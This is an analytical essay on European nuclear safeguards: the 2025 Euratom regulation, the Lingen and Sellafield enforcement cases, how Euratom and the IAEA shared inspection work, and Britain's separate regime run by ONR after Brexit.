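Under Article 79, the Commission sets out the details in a regulation, which the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, approves. The current rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which replaced Regulation 302/2005 and has been in force since 6 July 2025. A 2022 evaluation found that the old regulation worked but had gradually become less effective because of changes in technology and the nuclear industry.

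Operators still have to send the Commission an inventory change report for every month, within 15 days of its end. For the shipment of 10 March in the earlier example, the deadline would be 15 April, two weeks before the report is due at the IAEA. The revision mainly adjusted how much each kind of operator has to do, according to how useful its material and equipment would be for weapons. The main differences are now these:

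| Duty | Nuclear plants and large holders | Small holders |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary declaration of a new plant's design | as soon as the main options are settled | none |
| Inventory change reports | monthly | yearly, if the Commission grants an exception |
| Electronic list of items for inspectors | on reasoned request | not required |
| Particular safeguard provisions | a decision for each plant | one decision can cover many holders |

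The design rule is meant to let inspectors influence a plant's design before construction begins. Operators must submit basic information no later than their first application for a construction licence, and the complete declaration at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. The IAEA's difficulties at Tokai and Rokkasho support this approach. The regulation also adds questionnaires for underground repositories and for plants that pack spent fuel for burial, where inspectors will not easily be able to go back and measure the material.

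Operators must now submit most declarations electronically. Inspectors can draw a sample from the list of items without first copying out a plant's paper records, which should save them time.

A small holder has no more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material, equal to 1 kg of plutonium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. A government and the Commission can agree to treat several small holders as a single location. A laboratory whose small stock stays unchanged for long periods can ask to report once a year, but must report any change within 15 days of the end of the month. These arrangements seem to reduce oversight only slightly, since 1 kg of plutonium is an eighth of a significant quantity.

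The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023) would have covered nuclear material as well as equipment and technology that Euratom obtains under agreements with other countries. The version the Council approved covers only nuclear material.

### Four months of administration at Lingen

Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a company in Lingen in north-west Germany, exported nuclear material without notifying the European Commission in advance, so inspectors had no chance to measure or seal the shipment. The Commission also found that the company had broken the rules on recording inventory changes and on keeping operating records of changes in the quantity and composition of its material. As a result, inspectors could not trust the book inventory they were supposed to check the stock against.

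The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) records that the Commission heard the company's side and then placed it under administration as a sanction. The Commission set the period at four months, the longest the treaty allows, and limited the administration to safeguards, so the company would still run its own business. The German government agreed to the arrangements for the administering board on 15 August, and the Commission issued an enforcement decision a few days later.

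The company appealed, which suspended the sanction, and the Commission asked for immediate enforcement. The European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) on this request is dated 7 December, more than four months after the original decision. The judgment on the appeal followed in January 1993. An appeal can therefore delay a four-month sanction by more than four months unless the Court acts quickly.

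### The pond nobody could count

Sellafield is a large site on the coast of north-west England where the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) stored and reprocessed spent fuel. Britain belonged to Euratom from 1973 until Brexit. B30, one of the site's oldest buildings, opened in 1959–60. Its concrete ponds held fuel from Magnox reactors, an early British type, until workers removed the fuel's metal casing for reprocessing, according to an April 2004 parliamentary answer (Hansard, 2004). Over the years, some of the fuel and casings corroded into sludge.

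The corrosion had turned some of the fuel from items that inspectors could count into bulk material that nobody could weigh. *B30 Main Points*, Greenpeace's summary of the Commission's case, cites BNFL's estimate that the pond contained about 1.3 tonnes of plutonium, including 400 kg in the sludge. An error of 1 per cent in that total would be 13 kg, which is more than a significant quantity, and an estimate for corroded fuel at the bottom of a pond is probably less accurate than that.

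Algae clouded the water, much of the fuel lay unidentified in metal skips, and radiation limited each person to less than an hour's work a day. After every inspection since 1986, the Commission had told BNFL that it could not reach a satisfactory conclusion. It had no evidence that anyone had taken plutonium but could not rule it out. BNFL had offered various informal plans since the 1980s and carried out none. In March 2003 it presented another, which would take ten years, but the Commission was dissatisfied with how BNFL proposed to measure the material.

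On 30 March 2004 the Commission issued a directive to the British government under Article 82. Its announcement, *Nuclear safeguards* (2004), says that BNFL had broken the rules on accounting and on inspectors' access. Britain had until 1 June to submit a plan for ending the infringement. The Commission wanted BNFL to account for everything in the pond and make it accessible for inspection within a reasonable time. Loyola de Palacio, the energy commissioner, argued that the operator had known of the problem for years and done nothing concrete. The Irish Times' *EU warns UK to clean up Sellafield or face fines* quotes her as saying that the situation "calls into question the credibility of our safeguards".

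The British government was surprised. Castle wrote that it considered the safeguards rules a means of keeping nuclear material from rogue states, not a tool for health or environmental policy. This objection has some merit, because a government with its own nuclear arsenal has little reason to take old plutonium from a pond. But Euratom's rules also protect against theft and bad bookkeeping by companies, and Article 77 makes no exception for civil operators in nuclear-weapon states. The Commission argued that it had to apply the same standards to Britain as to the countries about to join the EU, such as Lithuania, which had a Soviet-built nuclear plant.

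Britain sent a plan on 1 June. De Palacio dismissed it as a draft with "no clear timetable, no detail . . . no money", according to The Irish Times' *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield*. On 3 September the Commission announced that it would take Britain to the Court, but it offered to drop the action in return for a clear timetable. British ministers complained that they had received no substantive reply to their plan before the announcement, as a September answer in Hansard (2004) records. They wanted to keep talking, and British officials maintained that B30 posed no immediate danger.

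Talks were still going on more than a year later, and in October 2005 an Irish minister told parliament that the dispute was unresolved (Oireachtas, 2005). The British ambassador had assured Ireland that safety and the environment would come first in the work on B30.

### A warning suspended within weeks

The next case concerned paperwork for the whole site, including THORP, its large plant for reprocessing spent fuel. On 15 February 2006 the Commission issued a formal warning to British Nuclear Group Sellafield, which by then ran the site. A Commission spokesman told the environmental news service edie that the company had not sent all the required information on time and had not reported technical changes to the plant. Unreported changes are more serious than late information because, if workers alter a pipe or a tank without telling inspectors, material may take a route that no camera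 or measuring point covers.

Inspectors had also found nearly 30 kg of plutonium unaccounted for in February 2005. That is almost four significant quantities, although measurement error alone can produce a discrepancy of this size at a large reprocessing plant. According to edie, the discrepancy did not directly prompt the warning. The European Commission's *Decision 2006/626* (2006) does not find that material was lost or diverted.

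The company had to show first that it had corrected the failures and would keep improving its accounts, and then that the corrections had worked. The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'* gives deadlines of four months for the first step and six more for the second. If the company failed, the Commission could take further legal action.

The operator replied that it was "fully focused" on accounting and worked closely with Euratom's inspectors. The British government said that the company had already held its own inquiry. But in late April the company asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the decision. The notice of the case in the Official Journal of the European Union (2006) summarises its arguments:

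- The Commission had no power to order some of the measures, including quality assurance for the accounts, because they went beyond the existing safeguards rules and intruded on the powers of national authorities.
- The decision rested at least partly on worries about safety, for which Article 83 was the wrong legal basis.
- The Commission had not told the company its objections or offered it a hearing.
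- The Commission had misjudged the facts, and its demands were disproportionate.

A regulator can easily prove that a report is late, but it needs clearer rules to require a company to have a quality assurance system that prevents late reports. The Commission issued a non-binding recommendation on operators' accounting systems in 2009, but the 2025 regulation requires operators to have an accounting system that effectively prevents, detects and corrects irregularities, and to keep records of their quality control.

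The Court never had to settle the question for Sellafield. Bringing the case automatically suspended the warning, and the two sides agreed to halt the proceedings and look for a solution. The company's deadlines were to run from publication of the decision, but it was published only on 19 September 2006, when the warning had been suspended for almost five months, so the deadlines never bound the company.

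Commission officials and the company met regularly and agreed on specific improvements. The company also had its own, wider programme to improve safeguards. After checking the results on site, the Commission concluded that the company had taken the necessary steps. The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010), the Polish summary of the decision that repealed the warning, adds that the company was continuing its own programme and that the Commission would follow it up through routine safeguards.

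### Whether the sanctions worked

The accounting at Sellafield improved after the 2006 warning, and the Commission verified this on site. The warning probably helped by giving the company a reason to negotiate and both sides something to trade. It is harder to say how much it helped, because the company had started its own inquiry before the decision and the improvements came while the sanction had no legal force. The improvements also took until 2009, about two years longer than the published deadlines would have allowed.

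A fine might have worked faster, but it may deter a state-owned company less than it appears to, because the money moves largely from one public account to another. The British safety regulator prosecuted British Nuclear Group after 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel leaked inside THORP and went unnoticed for eight months. *British Nuclear Group court case transcript and sentence* reports a £500,000 fine in October 2006, plus costs of almost £70,000.

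None of the Article 83 sanctions suited B30. A warning would have added nothing, because BNFL already knew about the problem. Four months under administrators would have been long enough to correct a ledger but not to empty a pond that needed ten years of work. Withdrawing the plutonium was impossible for the same reason that inspectors could not count it. Even Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, acknowledged that the corroded fuel made the Commission's demands difficult to fulfil.

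The Commission was therefore probably right to use Article 82 instead and turn to the government, which owned BNFL and could pay for the work. It also asked only for a credible plan with dates and funding, which Britain could produce by June 2004. Britain had no excuse for a plan without a timetable, even though the pond's physical condition prevented it from finishing quickly. Safety did not clearly require delay either, since Britain's own nuclear safety inspectorate had complained in 2000 that BNFL gave the project too little priority and had issued an improvement notice the following year.

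By October 2005 the directive had still not produced an agreed solution, and the Commission was partly responsible for how difficult a solution had become. It had reported unsatisfactory inspections for 18 years before it used Article 82. Greenpeace says B30 went out of use in 1985, but the British minister told Parliament that the building received spent fuel until 1992. If the minister was right, BNFL kept adding fuel for six years after the Commission first told it that the contents could not be verified. BNFL could have immediately obeyed an order in 1986 to stop deliveries, although this would not have cleared the pond.

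## How Euratom and the IAEA divided the work of inspection

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, Euratom had been inspecting Western Europe's civil nuclear plants for about a decade. The treaty required Euratom members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA verification as well, and the two inspectorates spent the next twenty years working out how to divide the work.

### The charge of self-inspection

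In 1958 the United States agreed to help Euratom's members build power reactors and to let Euratom inspect the American fuel, although the United States normally insisted on inspecting such exports itself. Opponents called this self-inspection. Sterling Cole, the American first director general of the IAEA, fought the arrangement because he thought it undermined his agency and would lead other regions to demand the same. He also complained, as Ozga records, that the United States was sorting countries by how far it trusted them.

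The Europeans wanted equal treatment and feared for their trade secrets. Jean Monnet, the French advocate of European integration, found it intolerable that Europe should be under controls that did not apply to the United States, Canada, Britain and the Soviet Union. Max Kohnstamm, a Euratom official, told the Americans that IAEA inspection would bring neighbours "whom neither of us trust" into the heart of Europe. American negotiators gave way because they expected Euratom to break off the talks if they did not.

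There was a good argument for trusting Euratom's findings. Unlike a purely national system, Euratom had inspectors from several countries, and they had legal powers over operators. A West German official who wanted to hide plutonium would have needed the help of inspectors from other countries, and France had every reason to look closely.

Regional inspection does not work if the member states act together, which is what the Soviet Union feared. *Intelligence Note from Thomas L. Hughes to the Acting Secretary* (1967) reported that the Soviets wanted the treaty to mention only the IAEA. They also objected to an American interpretation that would have allowed a united Western Europe to have nuclear weapons. An inspectorate run by those same countries was unlikely to reassure them.

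Euratom's secrecy also made it hard for its supporters to defend it. According to Ozga, Euratom refused to let American officials see its inspection reports or check the material in plants against the accounting records. By 1967 the US Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that it could not judge whether Euratom's safeguards worked.

### A treaty clause that does not name Euratom

The dispute over IAEA inspection held up the NPT's safeguards article for years. Bunn (2006), in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, describes the negotiations from the American side. The first US draft, in 1965, vaguely mentioned IAEA "or equivalent" safeguards, and the 1966 draft left the article out. West Germany and Italy opposed visits by IAEA inspectors, some of whom might be Soviet citizens, while Belgium and the Netherlands were more willing to accept them.

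The deputy director of the US arms control agency proposed a compromise modeled on company accounting, in which Euratom would keep the books and the IAEA would check them periodically, as an outside accountant does. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat, suggested that states could accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states", which allowed for an agreement with Euratom without naming it. Neither delegation had permission to compromise, so each reported the resulting draft to its capital as the other side's proposal. A revised version went to the disarmament conference in Geneva in January 1968.

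The clause settled who could sign an agreement with the IAEA, but left open how much the IAEA would inspect. Euratom's members without nuclear weapons signed the treaty but refused to ratify it until they had acceptable terms. According to an IAEA history, they demanded that Euratom's safeguards be considered equal to the agency's own. Bunn notes that the threat not to ratify also gave them leverage over the model agreement, INFCIRC/153.

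### The agreement of 1973

Euratom and its five non-nuclear members negotiated with the IAEA from November 1971 to July 1972 and signed the agreement in Brussels on 5 April 1973. Denmark and Ireland, which had joined Euratom after the talks, also signed. The agreement entered into force in 1977. The IAEA published the text as INFCIRC/193, *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973).

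Under the agreement, the two systems are not equal. Article 3 applies paragraph 7 of the model to Euratom, so the IAEA checks Euratom's findings partly through its own measurements. Euratom agrees to help establish that nobody has diverted material to nuclear explosives, which goes beyond its own treaty's test of whether operators use material as declared. Article 4 requires all parties to avoid "unnecessary duplication", much as paragraph 31 of the model does.

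A protocol sets out the division of labour, and Japan later obtained similar terms. Euratom collects the operators' reports, checks them and sends the accounts to the IAEA. The two inspectorates examine the design of each plant together and agree in advance how many days each will spend there. The IAEA's inspectors attend some of Euratom's inspections and observe the work whenever observation is enough for their purpose. They take their samples together with Euratom's, normally from the same randomly chosen batches. The agreed number of days is the IAEA's maximum only as long as Euratom does its own share, and the same condition applies in Japan to the Japanese inspectorate. A Liaison Committee handles disagreements.

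Fischer's *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, an explanation written for the IAEA in 1973, describes a "thin" layer of IAEA sampling on top of Euratom's "fatter" one. The IAEA could test the accuracy of both Euratom and the operator with less effort by duplicating some of Euratom's samples. Fischer wrote that this would work only if the IAEA could verify both sets of measurements and all samples were taken purely at random.

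Repeating a small share of Euratom's analyses is a good way for the IAEA to reveal an inspectorate that is careless or routinely dishonest, but it can easily miss a few carefully chosen falsifications. Suppose Euratom analyses 100 samples and the IAEA repeats 20 of them, chosen at random. If Euratom had falsified ten results, the IAEA would have about a 90 per cent chance of coming across at least one of them. If Euratom had falsified only two, the chance would be about 36 per cent.

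### Observation and joint teams

In the first working method, observation, a Euratom inspector counted, weighed or sampled the material while an IAEA inspector watched. This avoided measuring everything twice, but watching a measurement takes as long as making it. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, who then worked in the IAEA's safeguards department, report in their 1995 article *Safeguards in the European Union* that the IAEA needed 450 person-days a year for observation at one low-enriched uranium fuel plant.

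For more sensitive plants, such as those that enriched uranium or handled large amounts of plutonium, the Council of the European Communities approved a second method in September 1977, in which inspectors from both organisations formed a joint team with no leader. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979) sets out the rules for Britain, which were meant to make inspections there similar to those elsewhere in Euratom. The team divided the tasks itself and kept one set of working papers, with identical copies for both organisations. Any member could do a job that needed only one person, but inspectors from both organisations had to be present for a job that needed more. Each organisation could analyse its own samples, and each could attach its own seals until they agreed on a common one.

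The Commission's document estimates the inspection effort for typical plants:

| Example | Euratom (person-days a year) | IAEA (person-days a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast breeder reactor | 50 | 45 |
| Fuel store for that reactor | 300 | 300 |
| Reprocessing plant, 1,000 kg of plutonium a year | 670 | 630 |
| Mixed-oxide fuel plant, 300 kg of plutonium a year | 530 | 500 |

At the example plant for mixed-oxide fuel, which contains both plutonium and uranium, the two inspectorates together planned 1,030 person-days of inspection over about 300 working days, or more than three inspectors a day. The model agreement's formula limits the IAEA to about 520 person-days at such a plant, so the IAEA planned to use almost its full allowance even though Euratom's inspectors were doing the same work alongside. Joint teams may have spared operators some contradictory requests, but they saved the IAEA hardly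 any time.

Euratom and the IAEA also duplicated effort in sampling and research. The IAEA took more than 300 samples in Euratom's territory in 1990. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume that Euratom took at least as many, which would mean the two laboratories analysed over 600 when about half would have been enough. The organisations had cooperated on safeguards research since at least 1981, according to *Main features of the Euratom-IAEA safeguards R and D cooperation programme*, yet a decade later they were developing separate video surveillance systems.

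Part of the reason was rivalry. Larrimore, in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, recalls from his time at the IAEA that the two inspectorates had begun to compete, and that states with large nuclear programmes felt over-inspected. The IAEA was also less and less able to afford the duplication. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) notes that the agency's funding had not grown in real terms since 1985, even though its duties had increased. After Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light in 1991, the agency also had to look for undeclared plants. Meanwhile, it was spending about 1,500 person-days a year on three fuel plants in Western Europe.

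### One job, one person

In September 1991 the Liaison Committee set up a working group, which recommended abandoning both observation and joint teams. On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the New Partnership Approach in Brussels.

The central rule of the new approach was "one job, one person". If both inspectorates need to know how much plutonium a can contains, one inspector measures it and both use the result. Quality checks, such as repeating some of the measurements, are supposed to let each organisation reach its own conclusion. Inspectors in joint teams had often worked like this informally, but the new approach made it a principle and applied it to whole visits.

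The two organisations also agreed to use common instruments and procedures, share laboratories so they could take fewer samples, and cooperate on research and inspector training. Automatic equipment would replace inspectors where possible. At one mixed-oxide fuel plant, where inspectors had been continuously present, they planned to come for only four or five days a month once all the instruments were in place.

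Blix told the IAEA's Board of Governors in June 1992 that a genuine partnership would be acceptable, but arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks" would not. He said the IAEA had to have access to all necessary information and be able to draw independent conclusions. These requirements don't settle how many checks the IAEA needs before it can call a conclusion its own.

### A year at one reactor

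For example, Euratom and the IAEA agreed on an inspection scheme for 40 light-water reactors (the most common type of power reactor) that did not use mixed-oxide fuel. Each would have one physical inventory verification a year and three interim inspections at quarterly intervals, plus any inspections needed when spent fuel left the site.

Suppose a reactor refuels in June. Inspectors verify the physical inventory while the fuel is accessible, counting the assemblies and checking their identities. They also leave sealed cameras to detect unrecorded movements of fuel. In September a single Euratom inspector visits the plant and replaces the sealed camera unit. An IAEA inspector might make the December visit and a Euratom inspector the one in March. The three-month interval is suitable because a state would need one to three months to turn the plutonium in spent fuel into weapon components.

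The IAEA has no one at the plant in September or March, so it relies on the camera unit. The seals are meant to show whether anyone has opened the unit, and a separate device records where the inspector installed and removed it, because a genuine recording from the wrong place would be worthless. Staff of both organisations then review the pictures together in Luxembourg, where Euratom's inspectorate is based.

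These measures authenticate the pictures, but not an inspector's other observations at the plant. If the Euratom inspector notices a new door in the storage hall, the IAEA learns of it only if that inspector reports it. The scheme therefore comes closest to delegating inspection to Euratom in the months between annual inventories. The risk seems acceptable at a reactor, because a missing assembly should also show up at the next inventory and the IAEA can make some of the quarterly visits itself. It would be harder to accept at a plant that handles plutonium powder. In early 1995, one surveillance system also still lacked a device to reveal tampering.

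With three interim inspections a year at each of 40 reactors, sending one inspector instead of two would save Euratom and the IAEA a combined 120 trips a year.

### Where the savings came from

Thorstensen and Chitumbo give these figures for the IAEA's inspection effort:

| Place | Person-days a year in 1990–91 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| First mixed-oxide fuel plant | about 650 | 330 |
| Second mixed-oxide fuel plant | about 410 | 290 in 1993, with 150 expected later |
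| Low-enriched fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| All non-nuclear Euratom states | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

The three fuel plants account for a little under half of the 1,800 person-day reduction. The rest came from savings elsewhere and from the shutdown of two large plants, which would have reduced inspections under any system. The first mixed-oxide plant was also not fully operating. The figures therefore overstate what the New Partnership Approach achieved.

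The German fuel plant is better evidence, because the article attributes its 86 per cent reduction to fewer visits and to using a single inspector for interim inspections. But sharing explains only part of the reduction. In 1991 the IAEA introduced uniform criteria for how much inspection each type of plant needed, and at the German plant it mostly stopped doing more than these required. It could in principle have made that cut without any partnership. Euratom's cooperation mattered more where inspectors shared visits, samples and equipment.

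The IAEA used some of the time it saved to carry out inspections in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union. Operators benefited too, since they had fewer inspectors to accompany and the two inspectorates made fewer conflicting demands.

### Inspecting or auditing

In the second half of 2001 the European Commission had the work of its safeguards office re-evaluated. According to a follow-up document summarised in the European Parliament's *Euratom Safeguards Office. Report 1999-2000* (2002), the review led to recommendations on the office's objectives and working methods. The office also began drafting a new regulation. In the following years, Euratom moved towards auditing operators' accounting systems.

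An inspector who measures a can of nuclear material finds out what is in it. An auditor checks whether the plant calibrates its scales, trains its staff and follows up discrepancies, to judge whether its figures are generally likely to be right. Audits can uncover the cause of repeated errors, and they take up less of an inspectorate's time than constant measurement. But a plant with excellent procedures can still falsify a particular figure, especially if its government wants it to.

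The IAEA had good reason to be wary of this change. It could limit its own checks only because Euratom's were extensive. If Euratom only audited, it would move from what the IAEA in the 1970s called level II, verifying the accounts, towards level I, checking that operators can keep them. If Euratom had withdrawn inspectors, the IAEA could have sent more of its own under the 1973 protocol, so operators would have gained little.

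The companies also had mixed interests, since they might welcome fewer visits but not audits of how they manage their business. Sellafield's operator resisted demands of this kind in its 2006 court case.

Operators, national authorities and the Commission discussed the problem in a working group of the European Safeguards Research and Development Association. The December 2010 issue of the association's bulletin, ESARDA (2010), contains the group's final report and a paper on the role of audits in the Commission's cooperation with the IAEA. By 2014 the Commission was using parts of the audit method to supplement measurement and strengthen its evaluation of material balances.

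### Slovenia between two inspectorates

Integrated safeguards, which replace some routine inspections in states for which the IAEA has drawn its broader conclusion, came to the European Union in stages. Poland and Slovenia had them under their own agreements with the IAEA before they joined the common Euratom agreement. In 2010 the IAEA extended them to all the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states with significant nuclear activities.

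*Safeguards-Related Activities in Slovenia since 2000*, by Češarek of the Slovenian nuclear regulator, covers a country with one nuclear power plant, a research reactor and a handful of small holders of nuclear material. The number of international inspections has stayed fairly stable despite integrated safeguards, mostly between six and ten a year. This is not very surprising, since a country with so few facilities never had many routine inspections to cut.

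Staff from Slovenia's regulator have attended more than 82 per cent of these inspections since 2008, including some that Euratom made alone. An operator may therefore receive IAEA, Euratom and Slovenian officials at the same time. Slovenia is entitled to accompany the IAEA's inspectors but does not have to. Češarek considers its staff's presence important both for small holders of nuclear material, who may have one employee handling safeguards among many other duties, and for nuclear plants, particularly during inspections under the Additional Protocol.

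Slovenia seems to find the paperwork more troublesome than the inspections. Holders of nuclear material report to both Euratom and the national regulator. Euratom's definition of nuclear material includes certain ores that the IAEA's does not, which Češarek considers needlessly complicated. In 2019 the regulator wrote to ask the Commission about the definitions, and in 2020 it received a short but fairly useful reply.

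The Commission prepares some of Slovenia's declarations under the Additional Protocol and sends them to the IAEA. Slovenia sends others directly and a few through the Commission. Some other EU members have asked the Commission to collect and send more of this information for them. A regional authority can therefore relieve a small state of some work, but Slovenia has chosen to do much of it itself.

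Češarek also finds it odd to count every gram of depleted uranium in the shielding of industrial equipment when armies have scattered the same metal over battlefields. Slovenia asked for simpler reporting by small holders during the Commission's review of its safeguards rules in 2021, and the 2025 regulation partly met this request.

The Additional Protocol also added visits that the two inspectorates cannot plan far in advance. The IAEA makes about one such visit to Slovenia a year. In June 2020 it gave two hours' notice of one at the end of an ordinary inspection.

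### Fuel that nobody can measure again

In recent years Euratom has carried out about 60 per cent of its inspections jointly with the IAEA, and the two share the costs of equipment. The IAEA now plans its work for each state as a whole, based on how quickly the state could acquire weapons material. In its 2025 report on strengthening safeguards, the IAEA says it consults the state or regional authority about these plans. After it revised the method, the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell in almost all the states concerned.

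Finland's deep repository for spent fuel, built in the bedrock at Olkiluoto on the west coast, will test the partnership in a new way. An encapsulation plant above ground seals the fuel assemblies in canisters, which then go into tunnels. Once workers fill in the tunnels, inspectors can no longer count the assemblies or check their contents. A canister holding two tonnes of spent fuel with 1 per cent plutonium would contain 20 kg of plutonium, or two and a half significant quantities.

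Safeguards continue after fuel is buried, because someone could dig it up. Under the 1973 agreement, they end only if Euratom and the IAEA both determine that the material has been consumed, has been diluted beyond use or has become practically irrecoverable. Both therefore need a reliable record of every canister before it goes underground. The IAEA reported in 2025 that it was still preparing safeguards for repositories and encapsulation plants, including ways to build safeguards into a plant's design.

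A second, independent measurement before the canister is sealed costs little compared with digging the canister up to settle a doubt. Both inspectorates need the same measurement of the same assembly at the same moment, so under "one job, one person" a single inspector could make it for both. But once the canister is buried, an error or a forged reading would be much harder to correct than at a reactor, where inspectors can return in three months.

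## The United Kingdom's own system after Euratom

When the United Kingdom left Euratom, it had to replace everything the regional authority had done for its civil nuclear industry since 1973. According to *BREXATOM* (Sudakovova, 2019), Euratom had applied safeguards at every civil nuclear site in the country and sent the British accounts to the IAEA. It was also a party to Britain's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and Britain traded nuclear goods with the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan under Euratom's cooperation agreements.

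The question in the 2016 referendum did not mention Euratom. The government announced the UK's withdrawal from Euratom in March 2017, in the letter that began Brexit, and maintained that Euratom and the EU were legally joined. Silke Goldberg, a lawyer whom Sudakovova cites, disagrees and considers the withdrawal a political choice that reflected the government's reluctance to accept the jurisdiction of a foreign institution.

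### A replacement by the end of 2020

Ministers issued the Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 under powers granted by the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018. The regulations require holders of civil nuclear material to keep accounts and report to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already regulated nuclear safety and security. The main addition to Euratom's rules is that operators must have and follow an accountancy and control plan, which Euratom only recommended. The plan describes how the operator keeps track of its material.

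Britain signed a new voluntary offer agreement (INFCIRC/951) and an Additional Protocol with the IAEA on 7 June 2018. It signed cooperation agreements with the United States in May and Australia in August of that year, and now also has agreements with Canada, Japan and Euratom.

ONR also needed a computer system for the national accounts. According to *Annex A* of the invitation to tender, the system had to receive operators' reports, check them, show at any time how much material each accounting area held, and translate the reports into other formats. In May 2018, ONR awarded the contract to Axis 12, a British software company working with an American specialist in nuclear accounting (ONR, 2018). The system was to run alongside Euratom's from the end of 2018 and be ready to take over in March 2019.

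This would have left about seven months to build the system, but the Brexit negotiators agreed on a transition period during which Euratom kept inspecting. ONR took over at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020, 21 months after the date it had prepared for.

ONR still has no legal power to provide safeguards in the British overseas territories covered by the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, according to its *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*. The government paused its work on this problem in 2025 and resumed it in November.

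### What it costs to leave a shared inspectorate

The business and energy department (BEIS) estimated the annual costs before and after withdrawal in BEIS's *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018), an impact assessment:

| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Britain's contribution to Euratom's safeguards budget | about 5 |
| Euratom's spending on safeguards in Britain | about 9.5 |
| ONR's expected running costs | 8.6 to 9.5 |

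Britain took up 26 per cent of Euratom's inspection days but paid only about half their cost, so other members had in effect been subsidising its safeguards by more than £4 million a year. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy* records an early ONR estimate of £10 million for the additional cost of setting up the new system. By July 2018 the figure had risen to about £12 million.

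BEIS did not expect a smaller inspectorate to be less efficient, because ONR could share overheads between safeguards and its safety and security work. ONR thought it would need 30 to 35 people. By comparison, 26 per cent of Euratom's safeguards staff of about 160 would be 42.

BEIS's *The Draft Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations 20XX* (2020) forecast costs of £123 million over the ten years from April 2022, with about £11 million in the first year. The forecast includes a 20 per cent margin for optimism, without which the first year would cost about £9 million, close to what Euratom had spent. The government paid until March 2022, when operators began to pay fees. BEIS expected state-owned companies to pay £74 million of the total, including £59 million from Sellafield, so most of the money would still come from the public sector.

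BEIS probably underestimated operators' own costs. It expected the whole industry to spend between £500,000 and £800,000 on the transition and at most £100,000 a year afterwards. The energy department (DESNZ) later asked operators what they had spent, and most of those that gave a figure put it between £400,000 and £900,000 each over two and a half years (*Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations*, 2023). Some may have included ONR's fees, but a single operator could still have spent about as much as BEIS had expected from the entire industry. Operators complained in particular about the work that accountancy and control plans required.

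### Twenty inspections instead of 220

According to the UK government's *Euratom exit factsheet current UK regime*, Euratom's inspectors used to visit sites like Sellafield in three weeks out of four and enrichment plants every month. ONR's figures for 2025 are much lower, as are those for the year before in its *Safeguards Annual Report 2024*.

| | Euratom in Britain, 2014 | ONR, 2024 | ONR, 2025 |
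|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | about 220 | 26 | 20 |
| Rated green (no formal action) | not given | 25 | 18 |
| Rated amber (improvement sought) | not given | 1 | 2 |
| Person-days of inspection | about 1,000 | not given | not given |

There were 91 per cent fewer inspections in 2025 than in 2014. BEIS had expected ONR to start at Euratom's level and adjust the frequency as it gained confidence in operators.

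The two kinds of inspection differ, however. A Euratom inspection took four or five person-days on average, but ONR does not publish an equivalent figure. ONR also combines some visits with safety inspections. Its *Sellafield inspection ID 53947* (2026) describes one such visit, in which inspectors checked a production line's mechanical and control systems against both safeguards and safety rules. Still, ONR's 20 inspections would have to average 50 person-days each to match Euratom's effort in 2014.

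ONR also does much of its work in the office. In 2025 it checked all accounting reports from the country's 67 material balance areas and formally assessed eleven other submissions, mostly design descriptions and control plans. It rated two of the eleven amber. In 2020 BEIS forecast 7,242 person-days of safeguards work a year, about half of them for inspection and assessment. That half is more than three times Euratom's 1,000 person-days, but it includes desk work and time spent accompanying IAEA inspectors. The total is a year's work for about 33 people, so it doesn't measure time spent at the plants.

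Inspection had also been declining long before Brexit. According to Hansard (1997), Euratom spent just over 3,000 person-days in Britain in 1996, when its inspectors were almost always present at Sellafield and at Dounreay in Scotland. By 2014, this effort had fallen by two-thirds. In 2022, Sellafield stopped reprocessing spent fuel, the activity that takes up the most inspection time in Japan.

The content of the inspections may matter more than their number. ONR lists five types of inspection, covering accounting records, stocktaking, plant design, control plans, and systems for measuring and tracking material. Its descriptions do not mention inspectors measuring the material themselves. ONR checks, for example, that an operator takes a proper physical inventory. This approach resembles the audits that Euratom tried to introduce in the 2000s.

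Small holders of nuclear material get even less attention. ONR regulates more than 130 of them, mostly universities, research centres and small businesses, and assessed six in 2025. At that rate, assessing them all would take over twenty years, although the small quantities involved make this easier to justify.

### When site records and IAEA reports disagree

ONR sent the IAEA more than a thousand accounting reports in 2025, with about 500,000 lines of data. In 2024, reports from the same number of balance areas had about 300,000 lines. An operator that splits its stock into smaller batches will also report more lines, so a higher count does not necessarily mean closer oversight.

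Some of the reports sent to the IAEA differ from the records at the plants. ONR mentioned this problem at Capenhurst, a uranium enrichment site in north-west England, in its report for 2024, and at British sites in general in its report for 2025. ONR explains that the domestic regulations and the agreement with the IAEA have different reporting requirements, and that discrepancies arise when it converts from one format to the other.

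ONR does not give examples, but rounding shows how this can happen. Suppose a plant has three batches of 10.4 g each. The total is 30 g if one format rounds each batch to whole grams, and 31 g if the other rounds only the sum. The two ledgers differ by a gram although nobody has moved or mismeasured anything, and thousands of batches could produce a much larger difference. Corrections can have a similar effect if they reach one ledger a month before the other.

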